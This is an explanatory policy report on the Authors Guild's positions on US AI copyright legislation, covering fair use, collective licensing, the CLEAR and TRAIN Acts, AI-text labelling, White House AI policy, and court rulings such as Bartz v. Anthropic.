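# The Authors Guild's positions on US AI legislation and federal AI policy

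## The Authors Guild and what it asks of Congress

The Authors Guild is the oldest and largest professional organisation for published writers in the United States. It dates from 1912 and is based in New York. It gives its members legal help and lobbies on copyright, free speech and pay. Since early 2023, much of that lobbying has concerned generative AI, meaning software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or sound. Developers build these systems by processing enormous amounts of existing work, including many books still in copyright, mostly without asking or paying the authors. The Guild is suing OpenAI and Microsoft over this, but courts can only apply existing law, and much of what the Guild wants from Congress would be new law.

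The Guild has grown during the campaign, from more than 13,000 members in April 2023 to 17,500 in the Authors Guild's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) and more than 18,000 on the Authors Guild's *Press* page now. Its members include novelists, journalists, historians, poets and translators, and self-published authors can also join. Members elect the governing Council, which consists entirely of writers. Mary Rasenberger, the chief executive, has run the Guild since November 2014, and the author W. Ralph Eubanks is its president.

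The Authors Guild does not speak for all writers. When the US Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress on them, held a listening session on AI and literary works in April 2023, the National Writers Union and Authors Alliance sent their own representatives. Authors Alliance supports authors who want their work to reach wide audiences and who build on the work of others, and it disagrees with the Guild on most of what follows. The Guild does have a strong claim to the majority view on the unauthorised use of books to build AI. Citing its own surveys and others, it reports that more than 96 percent of authors object to the practice, though those authors may not want every remedy the Guild proposes.

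The Guild accepts that writers use AI as a tool and does not oppose the technology itself, though it urges them to write the words themselves.

### Fair use

Almost everything here depends on one unsettled legal question. Copyright gives authors control over the copying of their work, and fair use is the doctrine that permits some copying without permission. A court that has to decide whether a use is fair weighs four factors:

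- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
- the nature of the work copied;
- how much of the work the user took;
- the effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

Giella (2026) reported in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* that it was still unresolved in late November 2026 whether training an AI model on copyrighted books is fair use. No fair use factor decides the question alone, and the answer can differ from one work to the next.

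("Training" is the industry's word for building a model out of existing works. The Guild uses it under protest, because it makes a continuing use sound like a single event and makes a machine sound like a student.)

The fourth fair use factor is the most difficult for the Guild. Its main economic fear is market dilution, in which large numbers of cheap AI-generated books lower the sales and value of human-written ones, even where no single work is copied. Authors Alliance (2023) told the Copyright Office that this is the wrong test, and that a court should consider only the market for the particular work, not the author's other books or similar books by other people. In its July 2023 policy proposals, the Authors Guild (2023) called fair use "ill-suited" to copying on this scale because damage to any one work might be hard to establish. It gave that as a reason to go to Congress instead of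 waiting for judges.

### The programme

The Guild lists its demands in an undated FAQ on generative AI. The first two are consent and compensation, meaning that developers would need permission before using a writer's work and would have to pay the writers who gave it. The Guild argues that taking the work without asking is unfair in itself. It also argues on economic grounds that copyright exists to give people an incentive to write, and that this incentive fails if AI-generated text built from writers' books reduces what those books can earn.

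The Guild's third demand is transparency: developers would have to disclose publicly which works they trained on, so that authors could find out whether their own were included. In August 2023, the Guild and its allies argued that it would not be enough for companies to keep records that came out only under subpoena, because outside researchers could not then check the models for safety. They also expected public lists to push developers towards licensing books and away from pirate sites.

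The Guild's fourth demand is that developers obtain permission and pay when a writer's work appears in a model's output, or when a prompt uses the writer's name or titles. Copyright law does not protect style alone, so someone can sell a chatbot-written thriller in the style of a living novelist unless the text is "substantially similar" to the expression in an existing work. The Guild would accept a new right within copyright law, a free-standing right, or a federal right of publicity. The right of publicity, now mostly a matter of state law, is a person's right to control the commercial use of their name, voice or image.

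In *Legislative Proposals to Protect the Creative Professions and Mitigate Risk of Harm* (2023), the Authors Guild and its allies wanted the federal version to also cover a creator's style where the relevant consumers would readily recognise it. This is probably the Guild's most ambitious request. Its limits are also hard to define, given how much writers have always borrowed from one another. Authors Alliance sees no need for anything new and considers the existing similarity test a good way to handle the rare outputs that come too close to a real book.

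Fifth, the Guild wants authors, publishers, platforms and shops to be required to disclose when AI has generated a significant portion of a work. It argues that readers should not buy machine-written text believing a person wrote it, and it expects labels to make dumping such text on the market less attractive. The case for labelling has become more pressing since 2023. According to the Guild, the AI books that appeared on Amazon in 2023 and 2024 were mostly crude knockoffs, but by 2025 many met the retailer's minimum standards, and a reader might be well into one before noticing that AI had written it.

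Finally, the Guild asks Congress to keep the law as it is and give AI-generated content no copyright. It argues that protection would reward companies for using software in place of writers. A federal court reached the same result in 2023, holding that copyright requires a human author, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2025. The Guild would need a new statute only if courts later ruled differently.

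### Collective licensing and antitrust law

A consent rule would be hard to carry out because the rights in books and articles belong to hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps millions, and no AI company will contact them all. The Guild concedes in its FAQ that licensing author by author is neither efficient nor practicable. It proposes collective licensing instead, in which one body licenses many authors' works and distributes the fees, as the music industry has done for decades.

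Writers would register with a collective management organisation, either a new body or an existing one such as the Authors Registry, which already passes on royalties from foreign licences to American authors. The organisation would negotiate a fee with each AI company, within limits set by the writers, and share out the money. It would handle only books and articles by professional writers, not social media posts. Joining would be optional, and members could still make their own deals because the licence would not be exclusive. For models already in service, the Authors Guild wants an annual payment for as long as each model stays in use, arguing that nobody can simply extract a book from a trained model.

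Antitrust law is the obstacle to collective bargaining by authors. Authors who own their copyrights are competing sellers, and if they agree on a price through a common agent, a court may see price-fixing. Both the government and private parties could sue the organisation and its members. Employees who bargain through a union are exempt from these rules, but freelance authors generally are not. The Guild was already putting forward proposals on collective bargaining in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

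The Authors Guild asks Congress for an antitrust exemption, and the Copyright Act offers precedents. Several of its sections already let owners and users of certain works negotiate together "notwithstanding any provision of the antitrust laws", with a federal board to set rates if the talks fail. The Guild said in July 2023 that, apart from the antitrust problem, a voluntary opt-in licence needs no legislation.

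Past training is harder to license because developers may not be able to identify every work they used. For these uses the Guild proposed "extended" collective licensing, modelled on schemes in Denmark and Sweden. The Copyright Office would authorise an organisation to license a whole class of works, including works by authors who had never joined, unless they opted out. This would require a statute. The Copyright Office had considered such a scheme for mass digitisation and concluded in 2017 that it was premature. The Guild's FAQ, however, describes the licence for past uses as opt-in, which conflicts with the proposal, under which writers who wanted no part in a licence would have to opt out.

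Authors Alliance rejects the idea. It argues that nobody needs a licence if training is fair use. Even if training is not fair use, it says, most of the copyright owners might be impossible to find (the "orphan works" problem), and no suitable body exists to run the scheme. In reply comments that December, the Authors Guild (2023) answered that developers could still license books even if copying low-value web text might be fair use in some circumstances.

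In 2025 the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book, to settle a suit over pirated books. By April 2026, claims had been filed for 91.3 percent of the books covered, according to the Authors Guild's *Artificial Intelligence* page. This suggests that the owners of published books do come forward when the payment is large enough. It is weaker evidence about books in general, because the settlement covered only about 500,000 of the roughly 7.5 million titles Anthropic had downloaded.

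Collective licensing is also the part of the Guild's programme that has some White House support. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, recommends that Congress consider letting rights holders negotiate collectively with AI companies without antitrust liability, but says the legislation should not address "when or whether such licensing is required". This gives the Guild less than it wants, because an exemption would let authors bargain together without obliging AI companies to bargain with them. A developer who won on fair use could decline to pay.

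Musicians have been trying for something similar. The Protect Working Musicians Act, a September 2023 bill, would have given independent musicians an antitrust exemption to negotiate with streaming platforms and generative AI companies, but it lapsed without passing. *Indie Artists May Soon Negotiate Directly with AI, Streamers* (Houghton, 2026) reported that another bill on how such companies pay musicians was before Congress in June 2026. Meanwhile, the Guild has been working with Created by Humans, a private platform where authors can opt in to AI licences and negotiate terms without waiting for Congress.

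### From the first visits to May 2026

The Guild describes itself as the first creator group to go to Washington about AI. Its staff went in the last week of March 2023 with groups representing composers, photographers and visual artists, and the Authors Guild (2023) announced the visit on April 4. They met with the offices of fifteen lawmakers and brought preliminary drafts of possible legislation, which already included collective licensing. Rasenberger said it was the first chance many congressional staff had to discuss generative AI. A second visit followed in June.

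In July the Guild submitted written testimony to the Senate's intellectual property subcommittee for a hearing on the 12th. It asked for permission, payment, disclosure of training data, and compensation when AI output used a writer's style, name or work. More than 15,000 authors signed its open letter to the heads of AI companies that month.

On August 10, 2023, the Guild and twelve other organisations, including the Dramatists Guild and the Romance Writers of America, published their fullest joint statement of legislative proposals. The proposals cover the same issues as the FAQ and also ask Congress to delete a condition from Section 1202 of the Copyright Act. Section 1202 forbids removing information such as the title and author from a work, but only if the person removing it knows, or has reason to know, that this will help an infringement. Under that condition, a developer who believes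 that training is fair use can say that it knew of no infringement.

Later that August the Copyright Office opened a public inquiry into AI, which drew more than 10,000 comments. In its October comment, the Guild repeated the programme, asked for the antitrust exemption, and proposed extended licensing for past uses.

The Authors Guild's emphasis had shifted by May 20 and 21, 2026, when a delegation that included the novelist David Baldacci held twelve meetings on Capitol Hill. The Guild's *Authors Go to Washington* lists requests for consent before training, disclosure, permanent identifiers on AI output, accountability for harm, and action against foreign pirate sites. It does not list collective licensing, which the Guild had lobbied for as recently as 2025, or a right in one's style. A plausible reason is that lawmakers had by then written bills on the other subjects, so the delegation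 could ask them to support a particular text. The delegation met eight Democrats and four Republicans, and several offices agreed to follow up on legislative language. The Guild reported enthusiastic bipartisan support, though that falls short of a vote.

### Bills, drafts, orders and plans

The documents in this debate differ greatly in legal force. A bill is a proposed law that a member has introduced in the House or Senate. It becomes law only if both chambers pass it and the president signs it, or if they override a veto. Bills that have not passed die when the two-year Congress ends. The current Congress, the 119th, ends on January 3, 2027.

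A discussion draft is bill text that a member circulates for comment before introducing it. Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act was a discussion draft, according to Giella's account of late November 2026. The Guild supports the act, which would declare that unauthorised training is not fair use.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the federal government and cannot amend the Copyright Act. As the law firm Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations for a Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) explains, President Trump's order of December 11, 2025 directed two of his advisers to prepare recommendations for Congress, and the March 2026 framework was the result. A White House plan or framework states what the administration wants, but Congress must pass any new legislation it calls for.

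The White House asked Congress to preempt, or override with federal law, state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to bar states from regulating AI development. This could undo some of the Guild's work, because it has also lobbied state governments. One of the California bills it sponsored, which requires developers to publish information about their training data, took effect on January 1, 2026.

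## Bills on disclosing training works and labelling AI text

California now requires AI developers to disclose what they trained on, but federal law does not. The Guild has endorsed three bills in Congress that would. It lists disclosure after consent and payment among its demands, but in practice disclosure has to come first, because an author cannot license a use or sue over it without knowing it took place. Until now, authors have depended largely on journalists and other people's lawsuits to find out whether their work was used. In September 2023 *The Atlantic* published a searchable database of pirated books that developers had used for training, and the Guild followed with a checklist for writers who found their titles there.

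A novelist who finds that a chatbot can summarise her book's minor subplots might suspect that its developer trained on the book, but have no proof. Each of the three bills would give her some way to find out, but none would require the developer to ask her permission or pay her.

### Public notices

Then-Representative Adam Schiff introduced the *Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act of 2024* in the U.S. House in April 2024. It would have required anyone who created or significantly altered a training dataset for a consumer AI system to send a notice to the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The notice had to include a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the copyrighted works in the dataset, and the dataset's web address if it was public. It would have been due 30 days before the system's release to consumers or, for systems already on the market, 30 days after the Act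 took effect. The Register would have posted every notice in a public online database.

The novelist could have searched that database from home for free, but she might not have found her book, because the bill did not define "sufficiently detailed". A developer might have listed every title, or might have described a collection of 200,000 English-language novels without showing whether hers was among them. This problem has already arisen in California, where PYMNTS, a business news site, reported that the summaries developers had published under the state's law were short on detail. Schiff's bill left such questions to the Register's regulations but gave the Register 180 days to write them, so makers of existing systems might have had to file up to five months before learning what a notice should contain.

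An author who found her book in a developer's notice could have asked for a licence or sued for infringement under existing law, where the developer could have argued fair use. A developer that filed no notice would have owed a penalty of at least $5,000, but the bill gave the author no share of that money and no right to sue over the missing notice. The Authors Guild nevertheless called this kind of transparency "an essential first step", and Rasenberger said that authors would be able to find out that their work had been used and "demand a license". The bill went to the House Judiciary Committee and died when that Congress ended in January 2025.

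Schiff, by then a senator, tried again in February 2026 with John Curtis, a Utah Republican. Their *Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting Act* (2026), or CLEAR Act, is before the U.S. Senate. It keeps the 2024 bill's notice and public database but changes much of the rest. The duty would fall on anyone who uses a training dataset to train or release a generative model, even a model that a company uses commercially only in-house. The notice would have to summarise "each copyrighted work" rather than "any copyrighted works", which would make it harder to comply by describing a whole collection in one line.

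For a new model, the notice would be due 30 days before release or commercial use. For an existing model, it would be due within 30 days of the Register issuing regulations, so developers would know what to write. That deadline could fall about thirteen months after enactment, counting the time before the Act takes effect and the time the Register has to make the rules.

The most important change for the novelist is that the CLEAR Act covers only registered works. Copyright protects her book from the moment she writes it, but registration requires a separate form and fee, and authors often leave it to their publishers. If her publisher failed to register the book, the developer could leave it out of its notice and she would have no claim under the Act. In August 2026 the Authors Guild published survey results on publishers' failure to register authors' copyrights, and added registration requirements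 to its model contract. The law firm Snell & Wilmer thinks the bill's introduction alone should prompt owners to register.

If her book is registered and the developer files no notice, she could sue. The court could impose a penalty of at least $5,000 for each failure, but the money would go to the Copyright Office, and a developer would pay at most $2.5 million in penalties a year. Anthropic's settlement over pirated books was 600 times that cap. The court could also award her legal fees and order the developer not to train on her book or release a model until it filed the notice, and the cap would not limit either remedy. The order is probably the bigger threat to a large company because it might delay a release, although the company could end it at any time by filing.

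To sue over a missing notice, the novelist would have to show that the developer used her book, which is what she needed the notice to find out. A developer that filed a long list but left out her title would be hard to catch.

Even so, the Guild's support did not weaken. Rasenberger's endorsement, which Schiff's office published in *Creators Praise Sens. Schiff and Curtis' Bipartisan CLEAR Act* (2026), repeats much of her 2024 statement, including the phrase "demand a license". In May 2026, the Guild discussed a House counterpart with congressional offices. The Senate bill was still with the Senate Judiciary Committee in early December.

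### The burden of disclosure

A modern training set can contain billions of web pages. Because copyright is automatic, the 2024 bill would have covered nearly every recent blog post and product review in it, most of them written by people no developer could identify. Both of Schiff's bills require developers only to summarise works, not to trace their owners, but summarising every work would still be a huge job. The CLEAR Act's registration rule partly addresses this, since the Copyright Office keeps public records of registered works. Developers would still have to match their files against those records, and different works can share a title.

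Compliance would be harder for small companies. The CLEAR Act doesn't exempt them, and a $2.5 million penalty could close a start-up but would barely affect a leading AI company. Supporters reply that developers ought to know what they are using. Bria, an AI company that says it trains entirely on licensed content, endorsed the bill for putting the burden on developers, where Bria says it belongs. Bria has a commercial interest in this position, because a notice would cost it little and its competitors a great deal. But its example suggests that the cost depends on a developer's record-keeping as well as its size.

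Researchers have a stronger complaint, because the CLEAR Act applies to any release of a model, commercial or not. A university laboratory that gave its model away would have to file a notice. Katherine Klosek of the Association of Research Libraries (ARL) wrote in Techdirt's *In The Vacuum Of AI Legislation, Libraries Have The Playbook* (2026) that many proposals on transparency and provenance threaten to bring university research "to a halt". That seems too strong a description of the effect of filing a notice, at least where the laboratory knows what is in its data. But many laboratories use datasets that other people assembled, and an exemption for non-profit research would be easy to write.

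The libraries also object to new copyright legislation in principle. ARL's *US Copyright Register Perlmutter Addresses Law and Policy Issues During Oversight Hearing* (2026) explains that the Library Copyright Alliance, to which ARL belongs, holds that training is generally fair use and that the Copyright Act can deal with AI without amendment. According to the music news site mxdwn (2026), film studios have taken a similar position that existing law is adequate, and the Motion Picture Association was not among the CLEAR Act's supporters.

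The Guild argues that authors cannot enforce their existing rights without knowing whether their books were used for training. Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, agrees on this point. She told a Senate hearing in May 2026 that letting owners know when developers train on their works is a "critically important goal". If training is fair use, authors have much less to gain from disclosure, because they have nothing to license or sue over, but that question is still open.

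### A subpoena instead of a list

The *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act* (2025), or TRAIN Act, would let a novelist demand information about training works with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents. It would not create a public list. Two Democrats, Peter Welch and Adam Schiff, and two Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, reintroduced it in the U.S. Senate in July 2025.

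The author would draft the subpoena and swear that she would use the records only to protect her rights and that she believed in good faith that the developer had trained on her work. If the paperwork was in order, the clerk of any federal district court would issue the subpoena without a judge's approval, and she would not have to file a lawsuit first. The developer would then have to hand over copies of whichever of her works it had used, or records sufficient to identify them "with certainty". It would have to do this "expeditiously", though the bill sets no number of days. The Act would apply from the day it became law. It does not exempt models already trained or require her to have registered the book.

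This would give her a firmer answer than a summary in a database, but she would have to guess which developer to ask, repeat the process for each one, and probably pay a lawyer. The court could sanction her if she acted in bad faith. The bill does allow someone to apply on an owner's behalf, so an organisation such as the Guild might be able to act for many members and spread the expense.

If the developer ignored the subpoena, a court would presume that it had copied her book unless it could prove otherwise. That would help her at the start of an infringement suit, but the developer could admit the copying and still argue fair use. The bill also does not require developers to keep records of what they train on, so a court would have to decide whether a company that kept none had failed to comply.

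The subpoena protects trade secrets better than a public notice does. A developer's choice of sources can help make its model better than a rival's, and a notice under the CLEAR Act, which has no exception for confidential business information, would show that choice to every competitor. Under the TRAIN Act, the novelist could see only records about her own works, and she could not share them without permission. *Blackburn, Welch Hold Roundtable with Over 20 Artists* (2026), published by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, stresses this limit and points out that the procedure follows one that copyright owners already use against internet piracy. A developer might still face thousands of requests, but the TRAIN Act adopts the ordinary federal rules on subpoenas, which let a judge narrow or cancel an unduly burdensome one.

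Perlmutter called the TRAIN Act "a very creative idea", according to *Welch Highlights Bills to Support Farmers, Protect Creators* (2026), from Senator Peter Welch's office. She said much of the debate over compulsory disclosure had been about how much detail to require, and that the subpoena was an alternative. ARL, which considers other disclosure bills "unworkable and undesirable for libraries", has not explicitly opposed the TRAIN Act.

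The TRAIN Act is a compromise for the Guild. In 2023 the Guild objected that subpoenas leave outside researchers uninformed, and that objection applies in full to the TRAIN Act because of its confidentiality rule, but the Guild endorsed the bill anyway. Its explanation in *Welch Leads Bipartisan Bill to Protect Musicians, Artists, and Creators* (2025), from Senator Peter Welch's office, begins with "Authors have a right to know when their works have been copied." Backing both the TRAIN and CLEAR Acts makes sense, because a TRAIN Act subpoena could give a novelist the proof she would need to sue over a missing CLEAR Act notice.

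Madeleine Dean, a Pennsylvania Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the first House version of the TRAIN Act in January 2026. The Guild was again among the supporters that Dean's office listed. Blackburn has also included the bill in her broader AI draft. Neither chamber had voted on the TRAIN Act by early December 2026, and the bill tracker PolicyRisk still lists the Senate version as "Introduced".

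### Labels on AI text

Disclosure bills cover the works used to train a model, while labelling bills cover its output. The Guild already runs a certification mark, Human Authored, for books written by people. But the mark is voluntary, so readers can't tell whether a book without it was written by a person or by AI, and Rasenberger said in April 2026 that clear labelling of AI content was "the more effective solution". Her statement appears in *Foushee, Beyer, and Moylan Introduce the Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act* (2026), from the office of Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat.

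Foushee introduced two bills titled the *Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act* within a month. The April version (2026), H.R. 8479 in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require AI applications to embed a machine-readable disclosure in the images, video and audio they produce. Large online platforms would have to show the disclosure to users and could not remove it. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, would enforce these rules. The bill's provisions for text are much weaker. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, would set up task forces to support standards for labelling it. Rasenberger acknowledged this, saying that the bill starts with audio and video and "lays the groundwork" for text.

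On May 19, the day before the Guild's visit to Capitol Hill, Foushee introduced the second *Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act* (2026), H.R. 8893. This is probably the bill that the Authors Guild described after the visit as "newly introduced legislation requiring text-based disclosure standards". If so, the description overstates the bill, which keeps the first version's task forces but drops every duty on developers and platforms. NIST would have 90 days to set up the task forces, with places for creators' associations, and each would have another 270 days to recommend non-binding standards.

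The May bill has also gone furthest. The House Science Committee approved it 35 to 0 on June 25, as Foushee's office reported in *Rep. Foushee-led Generative AI Labeling, Frontier AI Safety, and Data Center Measures* (2026), but the full House had not voted on it by early December. The April version, which also had to go through the Energy and Commerce Committee, remains in committee. Dropping the binding rules meant the May bill did not have to go through Energy and Commerce, and probably removed most of the reasons to oppose it.

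The Guild also endorsed the AI Labeling Act, which senators reintroduced on the day of the committee vote. Rasenberger's endorsement, in *Warner, Schatz, Curtis Introduce Bipartisan Legislation To Provide More Transparency* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, is about books and articles. But the bill would require labels only on audio, video and images, as Music Business Worldwide reported in *US senators revive bill that would force AI-generated audio, video and images*. A working group would study text.

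Lawmakers keep postponing labelling rules for text, partly because text is hard to mark. An image contains millions of pixels, and software can alter many of them slightly to embed a signal that no viewer notices and that can survive resizing or compression. Text has much less room for hidden changes. Information attached to a file usually disappears when someone copies the words into another document, so a lasting mark has to be in the words themselves.

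One way to mark AI text is to make the model favour a secret half of its vocabulary. A detector that has the list can then count the favoured words, which would make up about half of ordinary prose. If at least 130 words out of 200 are on the list, chance is a very unlikely explanation, but at least 13 out of 20 would happen by chance about one time in eight. A novel has more than enough words for the count to be reliable. But having another model rewrite the whole text can erase the pattern, and someone using a downloadable model can switch the marking off. The "permanent identifiers" that the Guild asked for in May 2026 are therefore much more realistic for audiobooks and cover art than for the text of a book.

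For books, it may be easier to put the duty to disclose AI text on the person selling the work. Since September 2023, Amazon has required people who upload books to its self-publishing service to tell the company about AI-generated content. It adopted the rule after months of discussions with the Guild. The rule relies on uploaders' honesty but doesn't require a mark to survive in the text. The Guild wants authors and publishers to have a similar duty to tell readers, but neither of Foushee's bills would create one.

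## Fair use, the AI Action Plan and consent before training

The disclosure bills would help an author find out that a developer had used her book, but the developer could go on using it. The Guild's first demand is that developers ask permission before training on a book. The law may already require this, depending on how the courts apply fair use to training, and in 2025 both sides tried to get the White House to take a position on that question.

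They had an opportunity because President Trump had ordered his officials in January to draw up an AI Action Plan to keep the United States ahead in AI. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked for comments, and the public sent more than 10,000, according to Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025).

### What OpenAI and Google asked for

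In its March 13 submission, OpenAI (2025) argued that its models learn patterns from existing works instead of reproducing them, and that fair use protects this learning. It also said that Chinese developers will have unfettered access to copyrighted material, so if American companies lose fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over".

The requests that followed were milder. OpenAI wanted the government to discourage other countries from imposing their copyright rules on American companies, track how much data those companies can get, open up more government data, and monitor the lawsuits and weigh in where important principles were at stake. It did not ask for a new statute but would presumably welcome one, since elsewhere in the submission it listed the United States among the democracies that "do not clearly protect AI training by statute" and counted this as an advantage for China.

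Google filed on the same day. In its one paragraph on copyright, *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) defends "fair use and text-and-data mining exceptions" because they let developers use publicly available material without long negotiations. Text-and-data mining exceptions are clauses in copyright statutes that let people copy works to analyse them by computer. The European Union, Japan and Singapore have them, while American developers rely on fair use. Google did not ask Congress to enact one, and its copyright paragraph does not mention China.

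The headline of Engadget's *OpenAI and Google ask for a government exemption* is misleading, because the companies asked for support on fair use, which is existing law. The most the White House could do for them was to support their reading of that law, for example in a court brief. An exemption would be new law from Congress and could settle the matter for every developer at once.

One authors' group, Authors Alliance, did ask for an exemption. Its *RFI Response Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) predicts that the courts will find training to be fair use, but warns that this could take years. The Guild's suit against Google over the scanning of library books lasted more than ten years. Large companies can wait, while start-ups and university researchers may not take the legal risk. Authors Alliance therefore wanted Congress to add AI training to the examples of fair use in the Copyright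 Act and to create separate exceptions or safe harbours. It also wanted Congress to repeal the ban on removing title and author information, a ban the Guild wants to strengthen. Developers often remove this information because it can make a model worse, and each violation can cost them between $2,500 and $25,000.

Other supporters of fair use asked for less. In *Copyright and the AI Action Plan*, Sag (2025), a law professor at Emory University, urged the administration to endorse fair use and thought Congress should legislate only if the courts ruled against it. In *LCA Comments on Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Library Copyright Alliance left the question of training to the courts but objected to licence terms that take away fair use rights. A publisher can sell a university access to a database, for instance, on condition that nobody analyses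 the contents by computer. The European Union already refuses to enforce such terms against research organisations.

The Guild also filed comments in March. It says it opposed both new copyright exceptions and compulsory licences, which would let a developer use any book for a set fee whether or not the author agreed. It asked for voluntary licensing, backed by laws on disclosure, labelling and collective bargaining, and for no copyright in AI-generated works. Its account of the comments doesn't mention either company's submission. Because everyone was writing to the same mid-March deadline, the Guild anticipated the companies' arguments rather than answering them. Authors Alliance requested the new exceptions that the Guild opposed.

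The administration published the plan on July 23, 2025, and it did not mention fair use. In a speech that day, Trump said that paying for every work was "not doable". Officials then said the courts should decide the fair use question. AI companies liked Trump's remark more than the Guild did, but it had no legal effect, and the Guild does not ask developers to pay for every work.

### The Guild's answer in October

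OSTP soon asked for comments again, this time on federal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI. In a ten-page filing on October 27, the Authors Guild (2025) argued that copyright is not one of them. It said that AI companies should pay for books as they pay for other inputs, such as electricity, and that licences are available at a price they can afford. It also argued that unlicensed training will flood the market with competing books, and that if writers then leave the profession, the companies will eventually have worse material to train on.

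The comparison with electricity is a good reply to a developer who says it can't afford to pay, but it doesn't show that the developer owes anything. The Guild pointed out that Anthropic was then worth $183 billion and had about 1,500 employees. But even a rich newspaper can quote a novel in a review without paying the novelist, because the law doesn't give authors control over every use of their work. The comparison only holds if the law gives authors control over training, which the two sides dispute.

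The Guild's comparison to the early film industry is stronger. Studios had to license the novels they adapted, even though no market for film rights had existed before film. But a film retells the novel's story to an audience. Sag argues that a trained model mostly keeps general patterns rather than the wording of particular books, which makes training closer to indexing books for a search engine. The Guild replies that developers want the expression in the books, including narrative and style. It also quotes congressional testimony that models learn "different perspectives, opinions, and ideas", but this is weak support because copyright does not protect opinions or ideas.

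#### Whether developers could license books

The Guild has good evidence that a licensing market exists. Wiley, HarperCollins and the university presses of Oxford and Cambridge have announced AI deals, as have news organisations including the Associated Press. The Copyright Office has also recommended letting these markets develop without government intervention, according to AGORA's *Copyright Office Part 3 Generative AI Training Pre-Publication Version 2025* (2025), a summary of the Office's report on training. But the Guild concedes that it believes the biggest AI companies have turned down most of the recent offers. The companies have little reason to accept while a court might still let them use the books for free.

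Sag calls licensing on the scale needed to train a leading model "a fantasy". Meta trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Sag estimates that the print edition of *The New York Times* would take about 158,500 years to produce that much text.

This is a strong argument against licensing the whole web, but the Guild is mainly concerned with professional books and journalism. The court in the case that Anthropic settled found that the company had downloaded just over seven million pirated copies of books. If each copy had 100,000 words, seven million would contain about 900 billion tokens, equal to roughly 6 percent of Llama 3's training text. Licensing that many books at the settlement's rate of $3,000 each would cost $21 billion, far more than the "tiny" sum the Guild describes. But many of the copies were duplicates, and the rate came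 from settling a piracy claim, so ordinary licences might well cost much less.

A bigger difficulty is that copyright protects a hobbyist's blog post as fully as a novel, so a ruling that training requires permission could help bloggers as well as novelists. The Guild answers that training generally doesn't reduce the value of a post its writer gave away, so the fair use factor on market harm would favour the developer. That seems reasonable, but developers would then have to judge which works they could use freely, and would sometimes get it wrong.

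The Guild dismisses competition with China as a "red herring". American companies could buy licences, so a licensing rule would make books more expensive for them but would not necessarily deprive them of books their Chinese competitors have. OpenAI does not estimate how much worse its models would be if it used only licensed books, so it is hard to say whether losing fair use would end the race.

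The Guild does not address Sag's related point that a company could train its model in Japan, Singapore or Israel, where the law is more permissive, and then serve American customers from abroad or bring the finished model to the United States. Sag thinks this would be lawful because the model is not a copy of the books. If Sag is right, a victory for American authors could move training overseas without getting them paid.

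#### Lost sales and authors' incomes

The Guild fears market dilution partly because its members have sometimes seen AI-written summaries and imitations appear on Amazon by the day the real book comes out. It also cites a detection firm's finding that AI had probably written 82 percent of the books in Amazon's herbal remedies category. These examples show that AI books are plentiful in at least some categories, but not how many sales human authors have lost.

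Licensing might not help, because a model trained entirely on licensed books could produce just as many competing novels. The Guild answers that an author who can refuse a licence can also set conditions, such as a ban on imitations of her work, and that AI companies can block such outputs. Such conditions could protect an author from close imitations of her own books, but they would do much less about large numbers of AI-generated romance novels that don't resemble any particular author's work.

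The Guild's October filing combines income figures from two different surveys. Near the beginning, it states that full-time writers earn a median of $20,000 a year, "down 42% from the last decade". Five pages later, it gives the figures separately. Authors' median income fell 42 percent between 2009 and 2018, and full-time authors earned a median of $20,000 in 2022, only half of it from books.

The two surveys do not support a single trend. A 42 percent fall to $20,000 would mean that full-time authors' income started at about $34,500, a figure the Guild does not cite. Neither figure can measure the effect of generative AI, because ChatGPT was released only in the last weeks of 2022. The figures do suggest that many writers were earning very little before generative AI, and so might not survive even a modest loss of sales. The Guild makes this more careful argument later in the same filing.

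#### Worse books, worse AI

Finally, the Guild appeals to the companies' self-interest, arguing that if AI drives writers out of the profession, there will be fewer good new books and future models will be worse. This could happen, but the Guild offers no measurement of it, and existing books will remain available. Even a company that believed the prediction might not pay for licences voluntarily, since it would bear their full cost while its competitors shared the benefit of a healthy book trade. If the prediction is correct, this is a reason to require payment by law.

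The filing also claims that AI can only produce variants of what people have already written and can't match human authors for novelty. This seems to conflict with the warning that AI will take over much of the book market. Both claims can be true if machine-written books win on price and volume, but then the threat to authors comes from readers, or shops' search results, favouring the cheaper product.

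### What the courts have decided

Two federal judges in California ruled on AI training in June 2025, and the Guild's filing gives a rather selective account of both decisions.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books and scanning purchased printed books were fair use, but keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. The Guild told the White House about the piracy ruling, which it called "conclusive", but not about the training ruling. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, so no appeals court reviewed either ruling. *What Authors Need to Know About the $1.5 Billion Anthropic Settlement* (Taylor, 2025) calls this the largest copyright settlement in American history. The court gave the settlement final approval in July 2026.

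The settlement provided payment for piracy, but it may not be much use to authors in future. Under Alsup's reasoning, a developer could buy one copy of each book, scan it and train on it without asking anyone, and the author would receive a royalty on only that sale. Alsup also rejected the market dilution argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would create more competition for authors.

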